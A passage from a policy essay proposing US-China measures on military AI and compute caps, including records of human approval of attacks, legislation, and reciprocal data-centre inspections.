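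Each army could record who approved an attack and agree to show the other the relevant part of the record after an accidental clash. A government could forge the record, so this is weak verification, but it would give an honest government a way to explain an accident. In the United States, Congress could add a domestic penalty for a breach by writing the rule into law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in military AI, and neither has passed. China has no comparable way to create such a penalty, so Washington should rely on China's half of the pledge mainly where Xi has his own reasons to keep control.

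A compute cap isn't ready for signature, but the two governments could begin with a six-month trial in which each declares its large data centres and lets the other's inspectors into one commercial site and one government site. A later treaty should address each side's weaknesses separately. On the American side, Congress should write the cap into law, and the treaty should keep the limits in force for at least a year after either party gives notice of withdrawal. On the Chinese side, a law would not have the same effect, so the treaty should rely on quick visits to undeclared sites and let Washington suspend some limits if Beijing refuses one. Beijing would demand the same rights in return, and Washington would have to accept foreign inspectors at American military data centres.
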